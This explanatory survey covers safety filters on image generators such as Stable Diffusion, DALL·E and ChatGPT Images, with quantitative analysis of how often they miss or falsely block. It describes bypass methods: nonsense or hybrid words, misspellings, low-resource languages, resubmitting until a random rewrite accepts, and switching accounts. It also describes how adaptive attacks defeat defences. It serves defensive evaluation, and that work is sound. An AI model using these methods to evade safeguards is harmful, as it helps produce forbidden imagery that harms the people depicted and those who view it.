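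An image classifier can learn to recognise small birds if its training examples include them, but it will do worse on styles and subjects that the examples lack. Its developers can't list those gaps in advance, because a generator can draw things that nobody has photographed or labelled.

### Stable Diffusion's 17 concepts

Stable Diffusion's own filter has 17 concepts, each with its own threshold. The published code contains the concepts only as embeddings, so application developers who used the filter couldn't read what it blocked. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) identified 15 of the 17 exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two.

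All 17 of the filter's concepts concerned sex or nudity. None covered violence or gore, and the filter did not stop any violent pictures in the researchers' tests.

If the rules that B represents cover only the 17 concepts, the filter worked as designed. If they also cover violence, as many services' rules do, the filter missed the whole category. A better image encoder would not have fixed this, because the filter had no concept for violence to compare images with.

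The filter also compared pictures with three further concepts, all relating to children. When a picture came close to one of them, the filter became stricter by lowering its thresholds for the 17 main concepts. This gave no extra protection against violence, which was not among the 17.

Rando and colleagues also found that the filter did worse on content it covered when that content was only one part of a detailed scene. About half the pictures from one such prompt, an ordinary English sentence, passed the filter. The researchers attribute this to the distance between the embedding of a detailed picture and the embedding of a single concept.

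In their example of a false block, the filter blocked 8 of 15 pictures made from a harmless prompt about Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit. It blocked none when they replaced his name with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". The exact rate is uncertain with so few pictures, but the contrast suggests that CLIP placed pictures of Trump unusually close to a forbidden concept. A developer would not have predicted this from the list of concepts alone.

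The Stable Diffusion team acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect. They said they had hidden the concepts to limit users' exposure to explicit material. The researchers later learned that a plain list of these concepts was already online, in a repository that the filter's documentation did not link to.

### Blocklists and rewriting in DALL·E

OpenAI published much less about its filters for DALL·E. In *Exposing the Guardrails*, Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025) tested DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 without access to the systems' internals, so their account of the filters is an inference.

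The researchers concluded that DALL·E 2 used a blocklist followed by at least one other check. They altered the spelling of 25 terms that the service rejected. The altered terms got past the blocklist, but the later check stopped all of them. The researchers thought this check might compare embeddings but could not confirm it.

In DALL·E 3, OpenAI added a language model that rewrote the prompt before the image model received it, partly to get better pictures from short prompts. The rewriting also worked as a filter, because the language model could refuse a request or replace it with a milder one. For 33 English prompts that DALL·E 3 accepted, harm scores from OpenAI's own moderation tool fell by a median of 84% after rewriting.

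Rewriting doesn't fit the choice between F(p) = 0 and F(p) = 1, because the service accepts p but generates the image G(p′) from a different prompt p′. If p′ is harmless, the user gets an image without the forbidden content. If p′ keeps the forbidden content, the system still depends on later checks. When Villa and colleagues submitted 100 of the most problematic rewritten prompts to DALL·E 2, its filter rejected 23.

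The language model also introduced a new mismatch, since the same prompt could now be interpreted differently by two parts of the system. The language model accounted for negation, while the CLIP encoder behind the image model largely ignored it. In one comparison with a public version of CLIP, the embeddings of a prompt with and without "not" had a cosine similarity of 0.956.

Filtering was also uneven across languages. The researchers translated 42 test prompts into 27 languages. DALL·E 3 tended to accept more of them in languages with little text on the web, though rates varied widely among those languages. Prompts in two of these languages produced more than 2.3 and 1.4 times as many harmful images as prompts in English, according to an automated classifier.

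With older generators, a lack of training data in a language could weaken the filter, but it could also stop the generator from understanding the prompt. DALL·E 2, for example, mostly failed on simple Basque captions. A language model that translates the prompt into English removes this obstacle, but its own safety training may still work best in English.

### What a second filter adds

A service can run several filters in a row so that one catches what another misses. If two filters each miss 10% of forbidden requests and their errors are independent, 1% of those requests get past both (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01).

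That is a large improvement for a single request, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The two filters' errors are seldom independent, because the same kinds of prompt tend to be hard for both. Suppose one request in five is in a language that neither filter handles well. Each filter misses half of these requests, independently of the other, and catches everything else. Each then misses 10% of all requests (0.2 × 0.5), and 5% get past both (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5). That is five times the 1% (0.1 × 0.1) that would get past both if their errors were independent across all requests.

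| Relation between the filters | Both miss one attempt | At least one success in 10 | At least one success in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| Shared weak language | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| Identical errors | 10% | 65% | Nearly 100% |

The table assumes that every attempt is a random draw from all requests. An attacker who notices the weak language will keep using it. Each attempt then has a 25% chance of getting past both filters, so the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 94%. Averages over all requests therefore understate the risk from someone who learns from refusals.

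Resubmitting a rejected prompt unchanged can also work if part of the system is random. Villa and colleagues saw DALL·E 3 reject a prompt and later accept the same words, which they attributed to randomness in how the language model rewrites prompts.

Their tests also provide some evidence that different filters make related decisions. They submitted 84 translated prompts to both DALL·E versions. DALL·E 2 accepted 58 and DALL·E 3 accepted 55. Both accepted 47 of the same prompts, well above the roughly 38 expected if the decisions had been independent. An accepted prompt is not necessarily one the filter missed, because the picture may have been harmless.

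A limit on attempts lowers an attacker's chance of success more than a modest improvement in either filter would. If a service suspends an account after three refusals, an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt succeeds before the suspension only about 3% of the time. To get back to a 63% chance, the attacker would need about 33 accounts. Such a limit would also end most searches like SneakyPrompt's, which took about 24 queries on average against DALL·E 2. The limit works only if the service can link an attacker's accounts, and Villa and colleagues warn that a well-funded attacker could switch between accounts.

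Extra filters also add false blocks. If two filters each wrongly block 5% of harmless requests, independently of each other, together they block 9.75% (1 − 0.95²). OpenAI's 2025 system card for image generation in GPT-4o reports results on conversations that human testers had designed to defeat the safeguards. Letting the chat model refuse requests, in addition to prompt and output blocking, reduced forbidden output by about a third, from 4.5% to 2.9%, but more than doubled wrongful refusals, from 5.9% to 14.4%.

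### Overlap between two real checks

OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April 2026, gives enough detail to test the assumption of independence. OpenAI wrote prompts intended to produce forbidden pictures, let the model draw them, and asked whether its prompt check and its image check would each have caught the result. The "if independent" row multiplies the two miss rates above it:

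| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden pictures generated | 685 | 464 |
| Image check missed | 12.7% | 23.1% |
| Prompt check missed | 22.8% | 52.2% |
| Both missed, if independent | 2.9% | 12.0% |
| Both missed, as measured | 3.9% | 12.5% |

The two checks' errors were nearly independent here. In standard mode, both checks missed the same 27 pictures, compared with about 20 expected if the errors were independent, a gap that chance alone could produce about one time in twenty. It probably helped that one check used text and the other used pictures.

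The checks might not stay nearly independent during an attack. OpenAI designed the prompts to be difficult, but the card does not describe an automated search for prompts that both checks miss. An automated grader decided which pictures were forbidden by taking the consensus of ten judgements. If the grader and both checks all missed the same forbidden picture, it would not be among the 685.

By these figures, the checks were weaker in thinking mode, which lets the model reason before drawing, but the final result was no worse. In this mode the model turned many forbidden requests into harmless pictures, so only 6.7% of its pictures broke the rules, compared with 22.0% in standard mode. OpenAI's figures imply that undetected forbidden pictures made up about 0.9% of all pictures generated in the test in standard mode and 0.8% in thinking mode. A filter's miss rate can therefore triple without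 more forbidden pictures reaching users, if the generator draws fewer of them.

### Filters in current products

OpenAI's more recent checks rely less on fixed categories of words. The Images 2.0 card describes text classifiers that screen requests before generation. The version 2.5 card describes a language model that does this screening, along with a joint analysis of the prompt and any uploaded picture. A joint check can catch a request such as "make this look real" when neither the words nor the picture alone reveals the problem.

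In the larger 2.5 model, 1.09% of test prompts led to an unblocked forbidden picture, but the results differed between categories. For sexual content, the published percentages fit 193 prompts, of which 172 led to a block and 1 to an unblocked forbidden picture. For "nonviolent and violent wrongdoing", they fit 245 prompts, with 25 blocks and 7 unblocked forbidden pictures. If every block stopped a forbidden picture, the filters missed 1 of 173 forbidden pictures for sexual content and 7 of 32 for wrongdoing.

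Stable Diffusion's filter had a similar but more extreme imbalance. Nudity may be easier to recognise from a picture than the many kinds of wrongdoing that depend on context and intent. However, the samples are small, and the generator produced harmless images for 87% of the prompts in the wrongdoing category.

Figures from different cards are hard to compare. In the Images 2.0 card, OpenAI reports that about 0.9% of test pictures went undetected in standard mode, but in the 2.5 card it gives 1.64% for the same product, used there as the baseline. The test prompts or the grading probably changed. Within the 2.5 card, no model's share of unblocked forbidden pictures differed from another's by a statistically significant amount.

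The same caution applies to Images 2.6. OpenAI tested it on 3,077 difficult prompts, of which 1.72% led to unblocked violations with the Sunburst model and 2.14% with Flare, according to Arab48's *"تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026), a news report on the release and its system card. OpenAI said the overall differences from version 2.5 were not statistically significant.

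Images 2.6 can also produce short animations, which image filters can fail to catch in a new way. Each frame may be acceptable while the movement from one to the next breaks the rules, so a filter that checks frames separately would pass the animation. Arab48 reports that OpenAI introduced special restrictions for animations, some stricter than those for still pictures, but conceded that violations involving motion remain hard to detect.

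For video, OpenAI's *Sora 2* system card lists checks on prompts, output frames, audio transcripts and written descriptions of the scene. A description might include an action that no single frame makes clear, but that depends on how accurately the software describes the video.

Even a small miss rate can let many forbidden pictures through on a large service. OpenAI says people create 4 billion images a week with its products. If one in 100,000 came from a prompt as difficult as those in the 2.6 test, and the 1.72% rate applied, about 690 forbidden pictures would get through each week. The one in 100,000 is an assumption, because OpenAI's test does not measure how often people submit such prompts.

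*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) also covers two image generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. The project's summary page, *A Safety Report*, gives safe rates of 52% for Nano Banana Pro and 40% for Seedream on a set of test prompts called T2ISafety. Both had particular trouble with violent and disturbing content.

Nano Banana Pro tended to rewrite prompts to make the pictures safer, as DALL·E 3 had done. Seedream tended either to block a request or to let highly harmful content through. When a rewriting system is too cautious, the user gets a picture that differs from the request, perhaps without knowing why, whereas a block is visible. The rates can't be compared with OpenAI's 1% to 2%, because the prompts and the definition of a safe result differ.

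### Does misuse require nonsense words?

Evidence from real filters suggests that people can often get past them without optimised gibberish. Rando and colleagues used ordinary sentences, and they didn't need to disguise requests for violent pictures because the filter included no concept for violence.

A test of a much newer system, ChatGPT's image generator, supports the same conclusion. CybersecAsia's *Generative AI chatbot found to autonomously generate violent images from benign prompts* describes a BBC report on researchers who made small changes to a humorous prompt. The changed prompts did not explicitly ask for violent or sexual content, but the system produced it. The test shows that simple rewording could work, but it doesn't measure how often the public uses it.

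Public misuse exists on a considerable scale. Villa and colleagues mention online communities devoted to sexual AI images, with tens of thousands of members, and AI-made versions of well-known memes used to spread hateful ideas. It is unclear from these examples which prompts people used or whether they had to get past a filter. Anyone who runs Stable Diffusion on their own computer can turn the filter off and then needs only a plain description.

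## Defences, and what they cost

Defences mainly help online services, where the developer controls every step between the prompt and the picture. The table takes them in the order in which a prompt meets them. It again assumes that the service forbids birds, and shows what each defence should do with three prompts that draw them:

| Defence | "Apoploe vesrreaitais" | "uccoisegeljaros" | "a feathered singer on a branch" |
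|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary check | Block | Block | Pass |
| Probability check | Block | Block, unless a long sentence surrounds it | Pass |
| Single-token check | Block only if one token alone draws birds | The same | The same |
| Check on the text embedding | Block | Block | Block if the embedding is close to "bird" |
| Rewriting by a language model | Depends on whether the model recognises it | The same | Remove the bird |
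| Concept removal | Draw something else | Draw something else | Draw something else |
| Image inspection | Block if it recognises the bird | The same | The same |

### Checks on the words alone

A dictionary check rejects any prompt that contains a word missing from its list. It doesn't need to know what images the words produce, and it would have stopped "legrfy" and "shksje" from the 2023 draft of SneakyPrompt, as well as all of Millière's hybrid words.

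It would also block "a Nikon photograph of the Keukenhof gardens", because an ordinary English dictionary contains neither the camera brand nor the Dutch park. The developer could add dictionaries for other languages. The check would then still block "uccoisegeljaros" but allow "pájaros", so the blocklist would need the Spanish word too. Names, and compound words in languages such as German, are harder to cover because people keep inventing new ones.

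Attackers can avoid this check by using real words. When Yang and colleagues limited SneakyPrompt to common English words, it still got past most filters. People with unusual names or products can't avoid the check so easily. A service could reduce the harm to them by sending unknown words to a slower check instead of blocking them.

A probability check uses a language model to estimate how likely each token is, given the tokens before it. The usual measure is perplexity:

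perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the n tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. Three fragments of a made-up word with a probability of 0.0001 each have a perplexity of 10,000, so a threshold of 1,000 would stop them. But if the same three fragments appear in a sentence with 17 ordinary tokens at 0.1, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only 28. A harmless list of camera settings and art styles could easily score higher.

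The check could use the least probable stretch of text instead of the average probability. That would catch the made-up word, but also "Keukenhof". Neither version stops fluent rewording, because a language model assigns it high probability.

A single-token check rejects any token that produces the forbidden subject on its own. Maus and colleagues used such a rule to exclude obvious solutions from their search, and the search still found "louisiana argonhilton deta" for lizards. The earlier example with four fragments shows why, since each had a cosine similarity of 0.3 to "bird" but their sum had a similarity of 0.53. A threshold of 0.5 would pass every fragment and miss the combination, while a threshold of 0.25 would block the combination but also ban every other token with a weak link to birds.

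### Checks on the generator's own embedding

The next group of defences examines the output of the generator's text encoder. If "uccoisegeljaros" produces images of birds because its embedding resembles that of a bird caption, a check on the embedding can detect the resemblance even though the spelling is new.

Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Guard*, built a blocklist that works this way. The developer lists forbidden concepts, and the software encodes each of them. A small added network compares every concept c with the prompt p. It uses cross-attention to give more weight to the tokens related to the concept, so "bird" would count for more than "branch". The result is one embedding for the concept, h_c, and one for the prompt as seen in relation to it, h_p,c. The filter blocks the prompt if, for any concept on the list,

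1 − cos(h_c, h_p,c) < γ

where γ is a threshold.

To train this network, the researchers had a language model write prompts about 578 harmful concepts, then remove the concept from each prompt and leave the rest unchanged. In the bird example, "a bird on a branch" might become "a leaf on a branch". Training moves the first sentence towards the concept and the second away from it, so the network learns to ignore the branch. With these safe counterparts, a randomly chosen adversarial prompt looked more dangerous than a randomly chosen safe one 91% of the time, compared with 59% without them and 50% expected by chance.

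The test sets contained equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%:

| Method | Concept named | Synonym | Adversarial text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | 80.5% | 54.9% | 58.7% |
| Language model | 74.7% | 76.4% | 86.7% |
| Latent Guard | 86.8% | 82.8% | 82.9% |

Latent Guard did best on named concepts and synonyms, but the language model did better on adversarial text. The language model had only 7 billion parameters, and a current one might do better still. However, the model tested took 0.383 seconds per prompt, compared with about 0.001 seconds for Latent Guard. When prompts named one of 145 concepts that Latent Guard had not seen in training, the plain blocklist did slightly better than Latent Guard (89.5% compared with 86.7%).

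The developer can add a concept to the list without retraining, but the list has to be long. When Liu and colleagues kept only a tenth of it, accuracy on one outside set of prompts fell from 79.4% to 54.8%.

*GuardT2I* (2024) uses a language model to translate the prompt's embedding back into a plain sentence. If "uccoisegeljaros" comes back as "birds", an ordinary blocklist can catch it, and a human reviewer can see why. *GuardT2I* uses translation instead of classification partly because language models became more robust once developers trained them to generate text rather than perform single tasks. The translation can still be wrong, and an image generator with a different text encoder needs a new translator.

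*AEIOU* argues that the final embedding is already too mixed to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones well. Each layer of the encoder contains several attention heads, which process the prompt in parallel before the layer combines their outputs. Some heads separate the two groups much better. For every head, the method finds the direction that best separates the groups in the training prompts, then measures how far a new prompt lies along each direction and averages the results.

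This method caught 98.3% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 0.85% of safe ones. In the same tests, Latent Guard caught 50.2% and wrongly flagged 14.0%, and GuardT2I caught 71.0% and wrongly flagged 7.8%. On prompts from SneakyPrompt, Latent Guard caught only 24%.

The researchers who ran this comparison designed the winning method, and their data may have favoured it. All the safe prompts were captions from MSCOCO, a collection of ordinary photographs, while the unsafe ones came from other sources, including a website where people share prompts. The training prompts came from the same mixture. A detector could therefore score well partly by distinguishing photo captions from prompts that people write for image generators. Testing with safe prompts from the prompt-sharing website would show whether this happened and give a more realistic false-alarm rate.

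### Rewriting the prompt

A language model can replace a prompt with a safer one, as in DALL·E 3. This should work better against fluent rewording than a check on single words, because the model can infer that "a feathered singer on a branch" is a bird and write a prompt for a leaf instead. If the model doesn't recognise "uccoisegeljaros", it may copy the word into the new prompt. Deleting all unknown words would prevent this, but would also remove legitimate names such as "Keukenhof".

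Rewriting may still stop some gibberish that the model doesn't recognise, because a paraphrase that changes one token should usually break a string that works only in its exact form. Cherepanova and Zou found that most of their gibberish prompts for chatbots failed after losing a single token. Hybrid words are probably less fragile, since Millière could cut the source words in different places and still get images of birds.

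*DiSCO* (Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewriting often neutralises openly unsafe prompts, but that harmlessly worded prompts can also lead to harmful pictures. A language model that receives only the text has no basis for changing those.

### Removing the concept from the generator

Developers sometimes retrain part of the system to try to stop it from drawing a forbidden subject, such as birds, however the prompt is worded. One common method is to adjust the text encoder so that the embedding of a forbidden prompt moves towards that of a harmless one, while the embeddings of harmless prompts change little.

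Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested eight existing safety methods and their own, SAGE, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used NudeNet, a nudity detector, to count unsafe pictures. The unmodified model produced unsafe pictures for an average of 67.6% of prompts across five collections. One collection contained ordinary unsafe prompts, and the average for the other four, which contained attacks, was 75.9%.

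The researchers also measured how well each version followed harmless prompts. In a test called TIFA, software asks questions about each picture, such as how many dogs it shows or what colour the vase is, and another model answers them from the picture. The test has about 4,000 prompts and more than 25,000 questions. GenEval is a smaller test of objects, colours and counts. The table includes a selection of the methods:

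| Version | Prompts with unsafe pictures | TIFA score | GenEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 67.6% | 76.3 | 60.8 |
| SLD | 59.8% | 73.9 | 58.4 |
| RECE | 18.1% | 74.8 | 56.2 |
| MACE | 7.4% | 62.6 | 36.2 |
| STEREO | 2.5% | 69.9 | 46.7 |
| DES | 1.0% | 71.6 | 56.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.4% | 63.1 | 54.2 |
| SAGE | 1.2% | 75.4 | 59.8 |

AdvUnlearn produced the fewest unsafe images but lost 13 points on TIFA. MACE produced more unsafe images and lost even more points. Among the older methods, DES offered a better compromise. However, although DES was meant to remove only sexual content, its score on prompts about food fell from 84.1 to 71.1.

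Earlier studies had mostly missed this loss because they relied on FID and the CLIP score. DES even had a better FID than the unmodified model (16.23 compared with 17.23, where lower is better), and its CLIP score fell only from 26.5 to 25.5. These metrics can miss errors such as a wrong count, because a picture with two dogs can look realistic and match the general subject of a prompt that asked for three.

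Yousaf and colleagues attribute the loss to changes in the embedding space. They measure its spread as

S = average of ‖z − z̄‖² over the prompts

where z is a prompt's embedding, scaled to length 1, and z̄ is the average of all the embeddings. Suppose the encoder places "two birds" at (1, 0) and "three birds" at (0, 1). The average is (0.5, 0.5) and the spread is 0.5. If safety training moves the prompts to (0.96, 0.28) and (0.28, 0.96), the spread falls to 0.23, and the drawing network has less information with which to distinguish two birds from three.

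The real changes were smaller, with DES keeping 80% of the original spread and AdvUnlearn 72%. Within DES, the categories of prompt that lost the most spread also tended to lose the most accuracy. An experiment supports the claim that the contraction caused the loss of accuracy, which the correlation alone doesn't show. Adding a penalty for contraction to DES raised the TIFA score from 71.6 to 74.5, while the share of unsafe pictures hardly changed (1.0% to 1.1%). SAGE combines this penalty with another that keeps similar prompts close together.

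Concept removal should work against gibberish and hybrid words as well as fluent text, since it doesn't depend on recognising the prompt, but it covers only what the developer chose to remove. Yousaf and colleagues trained SAGE on prompts from the sexual category, so these results don't show whether it works on violent content. Zhang and colleagues report that earlier attacks have recovered concepts from models from which they had supposedly been removed.

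### Inspecting the picture, and what to do next

When an image filter finds a forbidden picture, the service usually withholds it. Two papers from 2026 propose giving the user an altered picture instead.

*Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) blurs only the harmful part of a picture. The system first measures how far the prompt's embedding is from the 11 nearest examples in a stored set of harmful prompts, and compares those distances with the distances to the nearest harmless ones. If the prompt looks suspicious, the system generates a picture but doesn't show it yet. It divides the compressed version of the picture into a grid, adds noise to one square at a time, and measures how much each change reduces the picture's similarity to the harmful examples. It then blurs the squares with the largest effect and shows the user the result.

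The researchers argue that this gives attackers less feedback than an outright refusal. But a blurred patch also gives feedback, because it shows the user that the system flagged something and where. The paper describes its sample results as plausible new pictures without blur, which doesn't match its stated method.

Disciplined Diffusion removed between 96.7% and 99.7% of the exposed body parts that NudeNet had found in pictures from the unprotected model, compared with 71% to 75% for Stable Diffusion's own image filter. In another test in the same paper, that filter still judged 14% to 24% of the attack prompts harmful after treatment with Disciplined Diffusion, depending on the threshold and the set of prompts. NudeNet looks for body parts, while the filter checks whether the whole picture resembles a forbidden concept, so the filter can still flag a picture in which a blur hides a body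 part from NudeNet.

The published figures also differ for one set of prompts from SneakyPrompt. The main results give 99.5% removal for the full system, but the test of its separate components gives 92.8%. The paper doesn't explain the difference or report how often the system flags harmless prompts, although the average CLIP score for those prompts hardly changed.

DiSCO redraws the picture. If NudeNet flags the first attempt, a language model adds words to the end of the prompt, up to 12 tokens. The system generates a quick, rough picture for each candidate ending and scores it:

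score = ½ × (average similarity to safe pictures) − ½ × (average similarity to unsafe pictures)

The comparison pictures come from the same generator, and people have labelled 25 of them safe and 25 unsafe. The search keeps the best four endings at each step and tries four continuations of each. It tests 4 candidates in the first step and 16 in each of the next 11, generating 180 pictures per flagged prompt. Each picture takes four denoising steps. If a normal picture takes 50 denoising steps, the search requires about as much denoising as 14 normal pictures.

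Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues tested four generators without other defences and four protected versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, using prompts from four attacks. On average, the share of prompts that produced unsafe pictures fell from 32.9% to 18.8%. It fell for every combination of system and attack, but it could not have risen, because NudeNet both decided which pictures to redraw and scored the results. A picture that passed the first time therefore counted as safe before and after.

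Much of DiSCO's improvement may come from changing the prompt at all. On 340 prompts that had all produced unsafe pictures, random endings left 73.2% unsafe and DiSCO left 63.1%, so random endings achieved nearly three quarters of DiSCO's reduction. Redrawing the unchanged prompts with new noise would help show how many pictures become safe without any edit.

A service that already runs NudeNet could withhold every flagged picture, which would reduce the share of unsafe pictures to zero by this test's measure. DiSCO's advantage is that some users get a harmless picture instead of a refusal, though not always the one they wanted. Its designers note that the added words occasionally cause things common in the training data, such as Minions, to appear in the picture.

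### Why most blocks can be wrong

Most of the prompts a detector blocks can be innocent even if its error rate is low, because abusive prompts are rare among those a service receives. Suppose 100 of 100,000 prompts are abusive, and the detector catches 95% of the abusive prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones. It would block 95 abusive prompts and 999 innocent ones, so only about 9% of the blocked prompts would be abusive.

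In general, if r is the share of prompts that are abusive, c the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of innocent prompts that it wrongly flags, then

share of blocks that are right = r·c / (r·c + (1 − r)·f)

The rates measured in *AEIOU* give these results for the same 100,000 prompts:

| Detector | Abusive prompts blocked | Innocent prompts blocked | Blocks that are right |
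|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | 50 | 14,016 | 0.4% |
| GuardT2I | 71 | 7,782 | 0.9% |
| Microsoft's Azure filter | 48 | 1,179 | 4% |
| AEIOU | 98 | 849 | 10% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 30 | 100 | 23% |

OpenAI's tool has the highest share of correct blocks but misses 70 of the 100 abusive prompts. A service has to decide how many innocent users it is willing to block for each abusive prompt it stops.

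Comparing detectors at the same false-alarm rate can change their ranking. *GuardT2I* claims to outperform the moderation tools of OpenAI and Microsoft by a wide margin, and in the table it catches more abusive prompts than either. But when *AEIOU* set every detector to flag 1% of safe prompts, OpenAI's tool caught 49.7% of abusive prompts, Microsoft's 43.1% and GuardT2I 34.9%.

A second check on the flagged prompts can remove most of the false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the detector in the first example and makes its errors independently, it flags about 90 of the 95 abusive prompts and only 10 of the 999 innocent ones. About 90% of the blocked prompts are then abusive, but five more abusive prompts get through. The gain would be smaller if both checks tended to flag the same innocent prompts, for example those containing an unusual name.

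False alarms also make it risky to suspend accounts after three refusals, the limit considered earlier. With a 1% false-alarm rate, an innocent user who sends 100 prompts has about an 8% chance of reaching three. Someone whose company name triggers the filter would reach three almost immediately. The limit would be fairer if it counted only refusals within a short period and ignored repeats caused by the same word.

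### Old attacks and adaptive ones

Most of the results above come from testing defences on a fixed set of attack prompts that other researchers had published. Such a test measures the share of those prompts that get past the new defence. In an adaptive test, an attacker who knows the defence searches for new prompts that get past it.

A defence can perform much better against a fixed set of prompts than against an attacker who knows how it works. A blocklist containing only "uccoisegeljaros" would stop every prompt in a test that used only that word, but an attacker who knew the list would use "voiscellpajaraux" instead. In practice, a check for non-English words stopped most of TextBugger's altered spellings but hardly affected SneakyPrompt, which could switch to ordinary English words.

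Even fixed tests with the same name can give very different results. The papers on DiSCO and SAGE both tested the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 with prompts from an attack called P4D, using the same nudity detector. *DiSCO* reports unsafe pictures for 34.1% of the prompts, while Yousaf and colleagues report 82.4% in the SAGE paper, probably because the two groups chose different prompts or settings. With the RECE defence, the figures are 4.4% and 26.1%, so a defence can look several times better in one paper than in another.

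The adversarial prompts in *Latent Guard* do not meet the adaptive standard because the researchers did not optimise them to evade Latent Guard itself. They optimised the prompts to match a forbidden prompt in the text encoder, which is the kind of similarity Latent Guard is designed to detect.

The main results for DiSCO and Disciplined Diffusion come from prompts released with earlier attacks. *Disciplined Diffusion* describes the SneakyPrompt collection as a test against adaptive adversaries, but SneakyPrompt had adapted those prompts to other filters. An adaptive attacker against DiSCO would look for pictures that NudeNet misses, since DiSCO would never redraw them.

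The 1.2% reported for SAGE also comes from existing prompt collections. Yousaf and colleagues also tested white-box attacks, which can use the model's weights, so they are closer to an adaptive test. SneakyPrompt's original experiments were adaptive in a more limited way, because the program searched against each filter directly but had only black-box access.

Among the newer defences, *AEIOU* makes the clearest claim to have withstood adaptive attacks. It reports that these attacks were slow and seldom succeeded, and that adding the successful prompts to the training data made later attacks less effective. However, the researchers tested their own defence, and an outside team might try harder to break it.
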